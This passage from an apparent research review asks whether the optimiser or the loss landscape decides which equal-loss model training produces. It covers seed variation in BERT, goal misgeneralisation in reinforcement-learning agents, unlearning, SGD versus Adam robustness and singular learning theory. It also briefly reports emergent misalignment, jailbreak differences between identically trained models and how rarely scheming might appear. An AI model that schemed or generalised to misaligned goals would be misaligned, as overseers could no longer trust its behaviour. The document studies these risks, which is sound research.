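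The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs for which a common shortcut fails. The shortcut is to answer yes whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. "The doctor visited the lawyer" contains every word of "The lawyer visited the doctor" but does not imply it. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, while guessing would give 50%.

Every copy, whatever its seed, got at least 96% of the passive pairs wrong, for example by concluding from "The senators were helped by the managers" that the senators helped the managers. Something the copies shared must have caused these errors, while chance affected how they handled a swapped subject and object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that attract the network equally, so small random differences determine which one training reaches.

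D'Amour and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a larger BERT, pretraining it five times and fine-tuning each result 20 times. Accuracy on ordinary examples again varied by only about one percentage point, and it had almost no relation to accuracy on the harder pairs (a rank correlation of 0.07). Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed mattered. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that, among the original 100 copies, those that relied on the shortcut were in different basins of the loss (low regions separated by higher loss) from those that didn't. This fits the explanation that the loss has many minima.

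### Underspecified training

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with similar held-out scores. One of their examples is an epidemic forecast with two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D.

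That rate is 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2, so both pairs of values fit the early data equally well. But with the first pair about 30% of the population has the disease at the peak, and with the second less than 5%. Gradient descent gave very different forecasts depending on the starting value of D.

The experiments tested whether retraining large networks with new seeds led to large differences on stress tests, whether ordinary scores predicted those differences, and whether random errors could explain them.

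| Models | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 image classifiers | Accuracy 75.9%, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated images: 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| 30 larger image classifiers | Accuracy 86.2%, standard deviation 0.1 points | Images with altered contrast: 46.2%, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| 100 BERT models that rate sentence similarity | Correlation with human ratings 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with gender statistics 0.3 to 0.7 |
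| 100 BERT models that resolve pronouns | Accuracy 96.0% to 96.5% | Correlation with gender statistics 0.26 to 0.51 |

For the BERT models, the stress test measured how closely a model's associations between jobs and gender followed the actual share of women in each job. Models with strong associations were hardly more accurate than the rest, so the task did not require strong associations. For pronouns, changing the random seed made the correlation vary nearly as much as it had between different types of model in earlier research, where it ranged from 0.31 to 0.55.

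Ten systems that detect eye disease in photographs also differed more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on ordinary test pictures. Two of them gave probabilities that were about equally reliable for the four familiar camera types but clearly differed in reliability for the new one.

One model may have a fault that another with the same score lacks. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network mathematically and found that a small shift in the inputs could triple one model's error while barely changing another's. If a model passes a stress test, its developer therefore cannot assume that a retrained copy would pass too.

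### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

An agent trained by reinforcement learning can remain skilful in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of this failure, which it called goal misgeneralisation. In one, the coin-collecting agent learned to go right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies but generally ignored the coin.

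In another game, an agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest required a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

The training algorithm used two components, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. In the coin game, these components learned different wrong goals from the same rewards. The critic gave the highest value to standing at the wall where the coin used to be. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

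Langosco and colleagues report that these behaviours were consistent across seeds, so chance is a poor explanation. The researchers point to the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm, but they did not compare optimisers, so it is unclear from the experiments which part of the training was responsible. Changing the data did help, as placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

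One agent's apparent preference for colour over shape turned out to depend on a detail of how computers store images. Researchers had trained the agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, simplified the maze to cut training from 40 hours of processor time to about 40 minutes, then trained more than 1,000 agents.

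Most of the agents also preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem, even though they differed only in their random seed. The agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent that has learned to find yellow objects through the red channel can detect the yellow gem but not the green line. An agent that uses the green channel can detect both, and the line has the shape it was trained on.

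On plain black backgrounds, an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line. This is good evidence that the colour channel matters, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the red line gave more consistent results in the original maze because the background pictures were not evenly distributed across the three channels. Agreement between seeds can therefore come from an incidental feature of the training environment.

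Later work on goal misgeneralisation has also tried changing the objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares maximising average reward with minimising worst-case regret, where regret is how far an agent falls short of the best possible reward. It shows that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not under the worst-case objective. In simple grid worlds, regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always reach the optimum. The worst-case objective separates agents that average reward scores almost equally, so it does not rely on the optimiser to choose between them.

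### Seeds in newer language models

Large-scale studies of pretraining find more agreement between seeds than the BERT experiment might suggest. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to five existing ones, for language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found that training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from a few outliers. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that two of the 410-million-parameter models gave predictions far from those of the others. Both had sudden jumps in loss during training and were also outliers in performance, so they are not good examples of models with equal loss.

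Agreement also depends on model size and word frequency. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the KL divergence between models trained from different seeds. During training, the models' predictions first became more alike, then moved apart, and later slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never reconverged. Predictions of common words agreed more reliably than predictions of rare ones.

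Models that look alike after pretraining can still respond differently to fine-tuning. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes 278 pretraining runs with different seeds. Performance in pretraining did not predict which networks would generalise well after fine-tuning, but the differences appeared early in fine-tuning and lasted. To rule out differences in loss as the cause, the researchers fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the point where each first reached a held-out loss of 0.960 ± 0.005. The ranking of the seeds was already established at that point. Runs that reached this loss sooner generalised slightly better, but the correlation was −0.38, so the number of steps accounts for only about 14% of the variation.

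This is stronger evidence than the earlier studies provide, because the networks are matched on loss rather than accuracy. It also shows that fine-tuning experiments that all start from one pretrained model leave out differences that began in pretraining.

Some of the evidence concerns safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five copies of each model on each dataset, with the same settings but different seeds. In some cases the copies' harmfulness scores varied substantially, at least when the models generated text with some randomness, which adds its own variation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examines whether identically trained models also differ in their vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training.

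Other results suggest that the training loss can matter more than which minimum a model reaches. They concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports experiments on models such as the openly available Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, fine-tuned on data such as risky financial advice. Different step-size schedules did not lead to meaningfully different minima. In most cases, models with lower training loss behaved worse in unrelated areas.

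*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied 12 open models and found that emergent misalignment appears late, after the model has nearly finished learning the narrow task. Two checkpoints from one run can therefore do the task about equally well but differ in how safely they behave. They may still have different losses, because loss can keep falling after task performance levels off. Researchers who match two optimisers on task performance alone could therefore attribute a difference in safety to the optimiser when it comes from the loss.

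### Two ways to add

Networks can also give the same answers by different internal methods. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers on a clock face with 59 hours. Many of the networks arranged the numbers in circles. The researchers found that these networks used two main algorithms.

The Clock algorithm adds angles. On an ordinary clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. To add angles, the network has to multiply the coordinates of the two numbers. A transformer can do this with attention, the mechanism that combines information from different parts of the input.

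The Pizza algorithm averages the positions of the two numbers. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies at 15° from the centre, as does the midpoint between 12 and 1. The midpoint between 5 and 8 lies in the opposite direction, at 195°. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on the line through these points, so the network can work out the answer from the line. The algorithm needs only averages and absolute values, which ordinary layers can easily compute.

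The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums differ. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

Clock and Pizza networks both reached 100% accuracy on held-out questions, so testing their outputs would not have distinguished them. But a Pizza network was more sensitive than a Clock network to changes in its weights. When the researchers kept only the three most important circles, the Clock network still answered every question correctly, while the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%.

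Zhong and colleagues found that the choice of algorithm depended on the architecture. They varied how much each network relied on attention. Networks that relied on it heavily used the Clock algorithm, and the others used Pizza. Wider networks had to rely on attention more strongly to use Clock. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, as both algorithms require, and in deeper networks the share was between 6% and 12%. So these two algorithms do not cover most of the solutions, and the experiment does not show whether SGD and Adam would favour different ones.

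Changing only the seed may have less effect on a network's internal structure. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four language models trained identically except for the seed and finds very similar large-scale structure in all of them. The study examines only one of the four closely, so it may miss smaller differences.

### Equal outputs and the return of removed abilities

In the Korean experiment by Lee and colleagues, two students copied an oracle model that had never seen Korean, but the student that started from the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster. Developers of real language models seldom have such an oracle, because making one would require finding and removing all the dangerous text before pretraining.

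The researchers therefore repeated the test with three existing unlearning methods, which fine-tune a finished model to suppress an ability. The suppressed models soon relearned the ability. The researchers then trained networks with random starting weights to copy the suppressed models' outputs. The copies relearned the ability much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without the unwanted data.

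The result also depended on how well the first step had worked. In the arithmetic version, one method left a model with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction, which it was supposed to keep, and 1.3% on multiplication and division. Another method left a model with 62% on the first pair and 6.8% on the second, and copying that model's outputs gave less protection.

Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting weights between the two extremes:

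(1 − α)θ + αβN.

Here θ is the weights of the suppressed model, N is random noise, β sets the scale of the noise, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0, the weights do not change, and if α and β are both 1, the network starts from random weights. After damaging the network, the researchers trained it to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs. Developers can choose α to balance the computation used in training against resistance to relearning. At its strongest setting, the method gave as much resistance as retraining from scratch on filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the computation.

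The two students are direct evidence that something other than the objective can make one model safer than another, by at least one measure. But they differed in their starting weights, so they differed in training method only if the term includes how the weights are initialised.

### The noise that an optimiser effect must exceed

Differences between seeds show that the objective does not determine which model training produces, but since every run used the same optimiser, they do not show that the optimiser influences the result. A different optimiser might make the safer outcome more common, less common or neither.

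Variation between seeds also makes an optimiser's effect harder to detect. In the BERT experiment, accuracy on pairs where the word-overlap shortcut fails had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Suppose a researcher trained five such models with SGD and five with Adam, and both groups varied this much. The difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 12 × √(2/5), or about 7.6 points, so a difference of less than about 15 points could easily be due to chance. With 100 models in each group, that threshold would fall to about 3.4 points.

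The noise can be smaller. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematical reasoning with three seeds. The standard deviation of the scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, was 2.7 a quarter of the way through training and 0.6 at the end, when the average score was 88.6. An optimiser effect of a few points might therefore be visible in the finished models, though three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise.

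Part of the measured variation can come from the test itself, because a limited set of questions favours some models by chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates the size of this effect from 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. For the smaller size, the standard deviation of the error rate across runs was 0.80 points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points on the whole population of such questions. For the larger size, the corresponding figures were 2.24 and 2.08. A bigger test set would therefore remove much of the variation between runs of the smaller model, but very little for the larger one.

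Averages can also hide differences between random seeds. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained on addition often fell into two groups, one that handled longer numbers well and one that handled them poorly. If two of five SGD models and three of five Adam models were in the good group, Adam's average would look much better, but the results would be weak evidence of a difference between the optimisers.

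A developer could try to use this variation by training several models and keeping the safest. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares models trained with different seeds to test whether those that are more robust on one test set are also more robust on another. It measures certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input will not change the output. For models of handwritten digits, results on two test sets had a correlation of at least 96.6%. For models trained on the Mars Frost image dataset, the correlation was as low as 31.1%, so a model chosen for its robustness on one test set might not be especially robust on another.

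Rare outcomes are even harder to compare. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one remained highly capable while strongly preferring a white gem to a yellow line. If a behaviour occurs in one model in 512, a researcher who trains ten models has about a 2% chance of seeing it, and would need to train about 1,500 for a 95% chance. If scheming were this rare, an experiment with a few runs per optimiser would probably find none, even if one optimiser made it several times more likely.

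## Experiments that separate the optimiser from the network and the data

There are two competing explanations for why training ends at one equal-loss model and not another. In the first, the training method, meaning the optimiser with its batch size and step size, biases training towards certain solutions. In the second, some solutions occupy far more of the space of possible weights, so almost any search would end at one of them. This space, with the loss as its height, is called the loss landscape. If the landscape mostly determines which model training reaches, switching from SGD to Adam will seldom make a model safer.

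The two-feature assistant illustrates the difference. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 1 fitted its single training example. Suppose a program draws both weights at random between −1 and 1, without using gradients, and keeps the first pair that fits almost exactly. The pairs that fit lie evenly along a line from (0, 1) to (1, −1). On the unwelcome claim, with truth 1 and approval −1.5, the output is 4w₁ − 1.5, so the assistant states the claim if w₁ is above 0.375. This holds for 62.5% of the line. The landscape therefore slightly favours the truthful answer, but an optimiser can still reach the other one. Starting from zero, gradient descent ends at w₁ = 0.4, where the assistant states the claim, while sign descent ends at w₁ = 1/3, where it withholds the claim.

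### Drawing networks at random

Chiang and colleagues (2023) drew random weights for real networks until a network classified every training example correctly, then measured its accuracy on new examples. With small training sets, the accuracy was comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. Random drawing does not favour any of the weights that fit the training data, so an optimiser's bias cannot explain why these networks generalised.

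The method is practical only for small problems. If a random network were equally likely to give any set of answers, it would fit 16 yes-or-no examples about once in 65,000 draws, and 50 examples about once in 10¹⁵. Random networks give some sets of answers more often than others, so the real odds can be better, but the number of draws needed still rises steeply with the number of examples.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give a theorem that covers larger networks. They consider a learning rule that draws a network at random from all those that fit the data, and call it the "dumbest possible" rule. They assume that some much smaller network could also explain the data. The large network can contain the small one in a huge number of ways. Suppose the large network has 100 units in each layer and the small one needs only 5 per layer. Each layer of the large network has 10,000 weights,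 but only the 500 leading into those 5 units need particular values. The other 9,500 can be almost anything, as long as the network ignores the units they lead into.

A network that fits the data by luck is much rarer. A network that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶ of getting 1,000 random training examples right. With enough data, the networks that contain the small one therefore far outnumber the lucky ones. Madhow and Wang prove that the error rate is at most about wdWD/n, apart from constants and logarithms, where w and d are the width and depth of the small network, W and D are those of the large one, and n is the number of training examples. Doubling the large network's width doubles this bound, although it roughly quadruples the number of weights. They also prove a version for data with some wrong labels.

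The theorem shows that networks could generalise without help from an optimiser. It does not show that this is why trained networks generalise, and it assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Like the two-feature assistant, a randomly drawn network could answer every ordinary question correctly and still be unpredictable when the true answer is unwelcome.

### Comparing SGD with random sampling

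Hubinger cited evidence from random sampling to argue that the details of gradient descent mostly do not matter. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) tests this by estimating two probabilities for the same function. The first is the probability that SGD, or a variant of it, arrives at the function when training a network to zero error. The second is the Bayesian posterior probability, which is the fraction of randomly drawn networks with zero training error that compute the function.

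In experiments on several standard networks and datasets, the two probabilities were closely correlated. A tiny fraction of functions had high posterior probability, and SGD mostly found functions from that group. The study concludes that SGD is not the main source of inductive bias.

Probabilities can correlate closely and still differ in ways that matter to safety. Suppose the functions' probabilities range from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³⁰. If an optimiser makes one function ten times more likely and another ten times less likely, a graph covering 25 powers of ten will barely show the change. But if the first function is a dangerous model and the second a safe one, odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the safe model become 1 to 10. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* treats differences between optimisers as a second-order effect that its approach can help to study.

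The comparison also can distinguish functions only by their outputs on a limited set of inputs, so two networks that agree on those inputs count as the same function even if they would differ on unfamiliar ones. Because it matches networks on training error, their losses may differ.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a formula for how strongly a landscape favours one region of weights over another. Apart from smaller terms, each region has the score

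n·L + λ·log n,

where n is the number of training examples, L is the lowest average loss in the region, and λ is its learning coefficient. The region with the lower score has the higher posterior probability, and the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds.

The learning coefficient, λ, describes how fast the set of good weights shrinks as the required loss gets lower. For example, if a network has one weight, w, and its loss is w², a loss below 0.0001 requires w to be within 0.01 of zero, and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, w can be anywhere within 0.1 of zero, and λ is 1/4. A region with a low λ is "simple" in the sense that few of its weights need precise values.

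Suppose two regions have equal loss, with λ equal to 2 in one and 3 in the other. With 10,000 training examples, the odds are 10,000 to 1 in favour of the simpler region. If the more complex region's loss is lower by 0.001 per example, its odds improve by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and it is favoured by 2.2 to 1. With only 1,000 examples, the same difference in loss improves its odds by a factor of e, and the simpler region is favoured by about 370 to 1. More data therefore strengthens the preference for the simpler region when losses are equal, but eventually favours the region with the lower loss when they differ.

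The formula has no term for the optimiser. If it described real training, training would favour the simpler of two equal-loss regions whether developers used SGD, Adam or Muon. If an honest model and a schemer had equal loss, which one training produced would depend on their learning coefficients, and the counting argument would have to compare those coefficients instead of the number of possible goals.

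But the formula assumes that training samples weights from the Bayesian posterior. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would do so if the random error in its gradients were equally large in every direction and at every setting of the weights, and the overall amount of noise were right. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant step size wanders around an optimum instead of settling, and that with suitable settings this wandering approximates the posterior. That result covers only the surroundings of one optimum, whereas the formula compares separate regions.

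For language models, the noise is not equal in every direction. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, prove that when a model predicts the text as well as possible, the noise in each direction is proportional to the curvature of the loss. It is large where the loss rises steeply and zero where the loss is flat. Full-batch gradient descent has no such noise, so the only randomness in its result comes from the starting weights. Singular learning theory therefore describes the loss landscape, but it is an open question how closely any particular optimiser follows the probabilities the theory predicts.

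### Replacing SGD's noise with a penalty

If SGD finds good solutions because of the noise from small batches, training without that noise should give worse ones. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, using ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They computed each gradient on all 50,000 training images and then changed the procedure step by step. The accuracies are averages over five runs.

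| Procedure | Updates | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, otherwise the same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training and new step sizes | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| As above, with a limit on the gradient's length | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| As above, with a penalty and larger steps | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The penalty comes from an analysis of SGD similar to Barrett and Dherin's. It is the squared length of the gradient on each small block of training images, averaged over the blocks. Barrett and Dherin's penalty uses the gradient on the whole dataset, so it is zero at every minimum, whereas the block version can differ between minima. If one half of the data has a gradient of 1 and the other half −1, the full gradient is zero, but the average of the squares is 1. The penalty therefore favours weights at which each block has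 a small gradient.

Adding the same penalty to SGD made little difference, which supports the idea that SGD already has this bias.

Geiping and colleagues showed that good generalisation does not require random batches. Their results also suggest that the optimiser matters. When they limited gradient length but added no penalty, full-batch training reached a training loss similar to SGD's, but its test error was about 6%, compared with 4% for SGD. Adding the penalty closed this gap but also changed the objective.

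The comparison also depended on tuning. The runs in the table used random flips and crops of the images. Without these, the full-batch method scored 89.17%, compared with 84.32% for SGD with its original settings and 90.07% for SGD after retuning. The full-batch method also matched or beat SGD on three other networks with its settings unchanged. All of these results are for accuracy on ordinary photographs, not for any of the measures of safety.

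### Equal losses from one optimiser

Liu and colleagues matched the loss more closely. They generated artificial text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196 for one dataset. They trained two transformers of the same design, each with 235 million parameters, using AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately. For one of the two, they added an objective meant to make the network less useful for later tasks without raising its loss.

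The losses were 3.204 and 3.206. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read the grammatical structure of sentences from each network's internal activity. On one task, its accuracy was 89.9% for the ordinary network and 83.1% for the sabotaged one. On another, it was 49.2% and 42.3%, respectively.

The sabotaged network proves that a worse solution with nearly the same loss exists, and AdamW did not reach it in the ordinary run. This is evidence for inductive bias, but because both runs used AdamW, it does not separate the optimiser's contribution from that of the loss landscape.

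Liu and colleagues attribute the bias to flatness. Text is never fully predictable, so batches keep producing noisy gradients even at a minimum. They prove that this noise moves SGD along the set of minimisers towards lower total curvature when the steps are very small and training is long. When AdamW training continued after the loss had levelled off, curvature fell and accuracy on later tasks rose. The sabotaged network's total curvature was 19.3, compared with 8.0 for the ordinary one. The experiments support the explanation only indirectly, because they used AdamW and the theorem is about SGD.

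### Robustness to noise and attack

In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) trained image classifiers on seven datasets with SGD, Adam and RMSProp, a relative of Adam, and repeated each combination three times. The three optimisers gave similar accuracy on ordinary test images. The researchers then altered the images with random noise and with two kinds of adversarial attack, which are small changes chosen to cause errors.

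SGD's models were the most robust on all seven datasets. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, their accuracy averaged 55.7% over the three disturbances, compared with 45.3% for Adam and 47.6% for RMSProp. SGD's lead over the better of the other two ranged from 3.5 to 16.4 percentage points across the datasets. If the optimisers were interchangeable, SGD would come first on all seven about once in 2,187 experiments.

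Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to details that the training task leaves unconstrained. They removed more than half of the fine patterns from training images, and accuracy on the original test images hardly changed, so a classifier can do well however it treats those patterns. Adding noise to coarse patterns harmed all the models about equally, but adding it to finer patterns often harmed the models trained with Adam and RMSProp much more than the others.

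A picture with three pixels shows how this can happen. Suppose the pattern (1, −2, 1) never occurs in the training pictures, and the gradient of a linear model at some step is (3, 1, −1). The gradient has no component along the pattern, since 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, so gradient descent does not change the model's response to it. Sign descent uses (1, 1, −1) instead, which does have a component along the pattern, since 1 − 2 − 1 = −2. The model therefore begins to respond to the pattern, and noise that contains it will disturb the model's output.

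Ma and colleagues show that, for linear models like this one, the harm from the worst disturbance of a given Euclidean length grows with the length of the weight vector. In a simulation with three inputs, sign descent's model was about 15% more vulnerable than gradient descent's by this measure. An earlier paper, *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), analysed a problem that Wilson and colleagues constructed in 2017 to compare how well such methods generalise. It showed that SGD's solution resists both kinds of attack better than an adaptive method's.

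The type of disturbance matters, though. In the two-feature model, gradient descent ended at (0.4, 0.2) and sign descent at (1/3, 1/3). The largest change an attacker can cause in the output is:

| Limit on the attack | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| Total Euclidean length of 1 | 0.447 | 0.471 |
| Each feature can change by 1 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| Changes to all features add up to 1 | 0.400 | 0.333 |

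Ma and colleagues used attacks with limits like the first two. Adam could do better against an attack with the third kind of limit, because its bias towards small maximum weights protects against that kind of attack.

In the full-size networks, they measured an upper bound on how much the output can change when the input changes. The bound was lowest for SGD on every dataset, as their explanation predicts. But on CIFAR-100 the bounds were almost equal (40.4 for SGD, 41.9 for Adam and 41.7 for RMSProp), while the robust accuracies were 8 to 10 points apart. The bound is loose, so it cannot account for the size of the difference.

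### Simple and richer features

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports cases in which Adam gives the better model. It analyses a small network that has to separate two classes of points. In one version, the negative class lies around (−0.375, 0) and the positive class forms two clusters around (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). The first coordinate alone predicts the class well, but the best classifier uses both coordinates.

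Gradient descent with infinitely small steps provably relies only on the first coordinate, x₁. Sign descent, again standing in for Adam, learns to use both coordinates. In simplified form, the gradient descent classifier outputs "positive" if x₁ is above zero, and the sign descent classifier does so if 3x₁ + |x₂| is above zero. The point (−0.05, 0.35) is much closer to a positive cluster than to the negative one, but only the sign descent classifier labels it positive.

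The theorem assumes unlimited data and a loss that keeps falling as the weights grow. Such a loss has no minimum, so the proof compares the two methods by the directions in which their weights grow.

Vasudeva and colleagues also ran experiments on data with spurious features, which predict the right answer in training but not elsewhere. In one, the colour of a patch on each digit image matched the image's class during training, and they reversed the match in the test. Networks trained with Adam did better than those trained with SGD. They were also more accurate on the worst-performing group in four standard datasets, two of images and two of text.

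This result and the apparently opposite one from Ma and colleagues could have the same cause, which is that Adam may make more use of weak features. If so, Adam will help when those features contain real information that a shortcut omits, and hurt when they are fine-grained patterns irrelevant to the task. For the question-answering assistant, Adam would be safer if approval were the easy feature and truth the weak one, and more dangerous if the reverse were true. Neither study tests this explanation directly, and Vasudeva and colleagues say they do not claim that one optimiser is always better.

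### Forgetting and internal structure

An optimiser may also affect what a network retains through later training. Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits in three stages, each with the pixels shuffled differently. They ran this ten times with each of SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, giving all three the same starting weights each time. After the last stage, the networks trained with Shampoo had the highest average accuracy across the three shufflings.

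The researchers also measured how many dimensions the networks' internal activity occupied. A layer of 100 units can use up to 100 dimensions, but it uses fewer if its units tend to rise and fall together. The network trained with Shampoo used the fewest. Pascanu and colleagues suggest that SGD and AdamW adjust each weight without accounting for the others, so they overshoot and need later corrections, which spread information over more dimensions than necessary. Shampoo partly accounts for how weights interact. If it packs a task into fewer dimensions, later training is less likely to disturb what the network has learned.

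They tuned each optimiser separately, which is good practice, but stopped each stage when the error on test images was lowest, so the networks may have had different training losses. If Shampoo's networks stopped after smaller changes to their weights, they might have forgotten less for that reason alone.

In a second experiment, networks learned two digits at a time, with one pass through the images of each pair. The network trained with Adam did well only on the last pair, while the one trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Reducing Adam's step size did not help, which makes it less likely that large steps caused the forgetting. However, the comparison still does not match the two networks' losses.

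Less forgetting could help or harm safety. A model might retain more of its safety training when a customer fine-tunes it, but it might also retain a dangerous ability that its developers were trying to remove. Pascanu and colleagues tested neither case.

Pascanu and colleagues also discuss how to design an optimiser for a particular property. One example is an optimiser that multiplies each weight's update by a power of the weight's size. If the power is 1 and two weights of 1 and 0.01 have equal gradients, the first moves 100 times as far as the second. Small weights therefore tend to stay small, and developers can delete many of them with little effect on performance. An earlier method produced the same effect by changing the network's parameterisation, and they argue that changing the optimiser is equivalent. In this case, the bias can be attributed to either the optimiser or the network.

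### How well the studies isolate the optimiser

Measured against the list of controls, each study has a different gap.

| Study | What differs | Controls in place | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Random drawing or SGD | Same data; perfect training accuracy | Very few training examples |
| *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* | SGD and its variants or random sampling | Same data; zero training error | Losses can differ |
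| Geiping and colleagues | Small batches or full batch | Same network and data; five runs; similar loss before the penalty | The penalty changes the objective |
| Liu and colleagues | Extra harmful objective or none | Same network design; losses within 0.002 | Only one optimiser |
| Ma and colleagues | SGD, Adam or RMSProp | Same data; a search over step sizes; three runs | No matching of training loss |
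| Vasudeva and colleagues (theorem) | Gradient descent or sign descent | Same objective, data and network | The loss has no minimum |
| Pascanu and colleagues | SGD, AdamW or Shampoo | Same starting weights; separate tuning; ten seeds | Stopping on test error |

Ma and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about safety, because they compared optimisers and measured behaviour on disturbed inputs. Their result is too consistent to be chance, but unequal training losses could explain part of it. They chose the model with the best accuracy on held-out images, and an optimiser that reaches its best accuracy at a lower training loss may also produce larger weights, which would make its model more sensitive to noise. Repeating the experiment at matched training loss would show how much of SGD's advantage remains.

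### Where the landscape and optimiser accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides measure different things. The random-sampling experiments measure average performance on inputs like the training data, where Ma and colleagues also found only small differences between optimisers. They found large differences on disturbed images, about which random sampling provides no evidence. The landscape could explain why almost every trained network recognises ordinary photographs, while the optimiser affects how well it recognises noisy ones.

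The accounts do conflict if the landscape is taken to determine the whole function. SGD and Adam should then reach any given function about equally often. The share-price study by Cortesi and colleagues is evidence against this, because switching optimisers usually changed the predictions more than repeating a run did.

The findings also conflict over what causes the preference for simple functions. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* attributes it mainly to the network, while Vasudeva and colleagues find that training the same network with gradient descent produces a stronger preference than training it with Adam. Both could be right if the network accounts for most of the preference and the optimiser adjusts it.

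Researchers could test this on a problem small enough that they could find networks that fit the data by drawing them at random. They would train other networks to the same loss with SGD and Adam, then give all three groups the same tests with noise and reversed shortcuts. If the SGD networks behaved like the random ones and the Adam networks did not, the difference would come from Adam's bias. If all three groups behaved alike, the loss landscape would be the better explanation, even for behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

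## Experiments comparing reinforcement learning, imitation and preference training

This section uses "training method" in its wide sense. The meaning of a comparison between reinforcement learning and imitation depends on whether the researchers kept the objective, the data and the final score the same.

Without those controls, the differences can be very large. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert describes a 2025 study by Chu and colleagues in which a model practised visual navigation with compass directions. The test then replaced directions such as north and east with left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on this test from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, lowered it to 1.3%. It is unclear from these figures whether the algorithm or the data caused the drop, since one model learned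 from its own attempts and the other from fixed answers.

### Forgetting at equal performance

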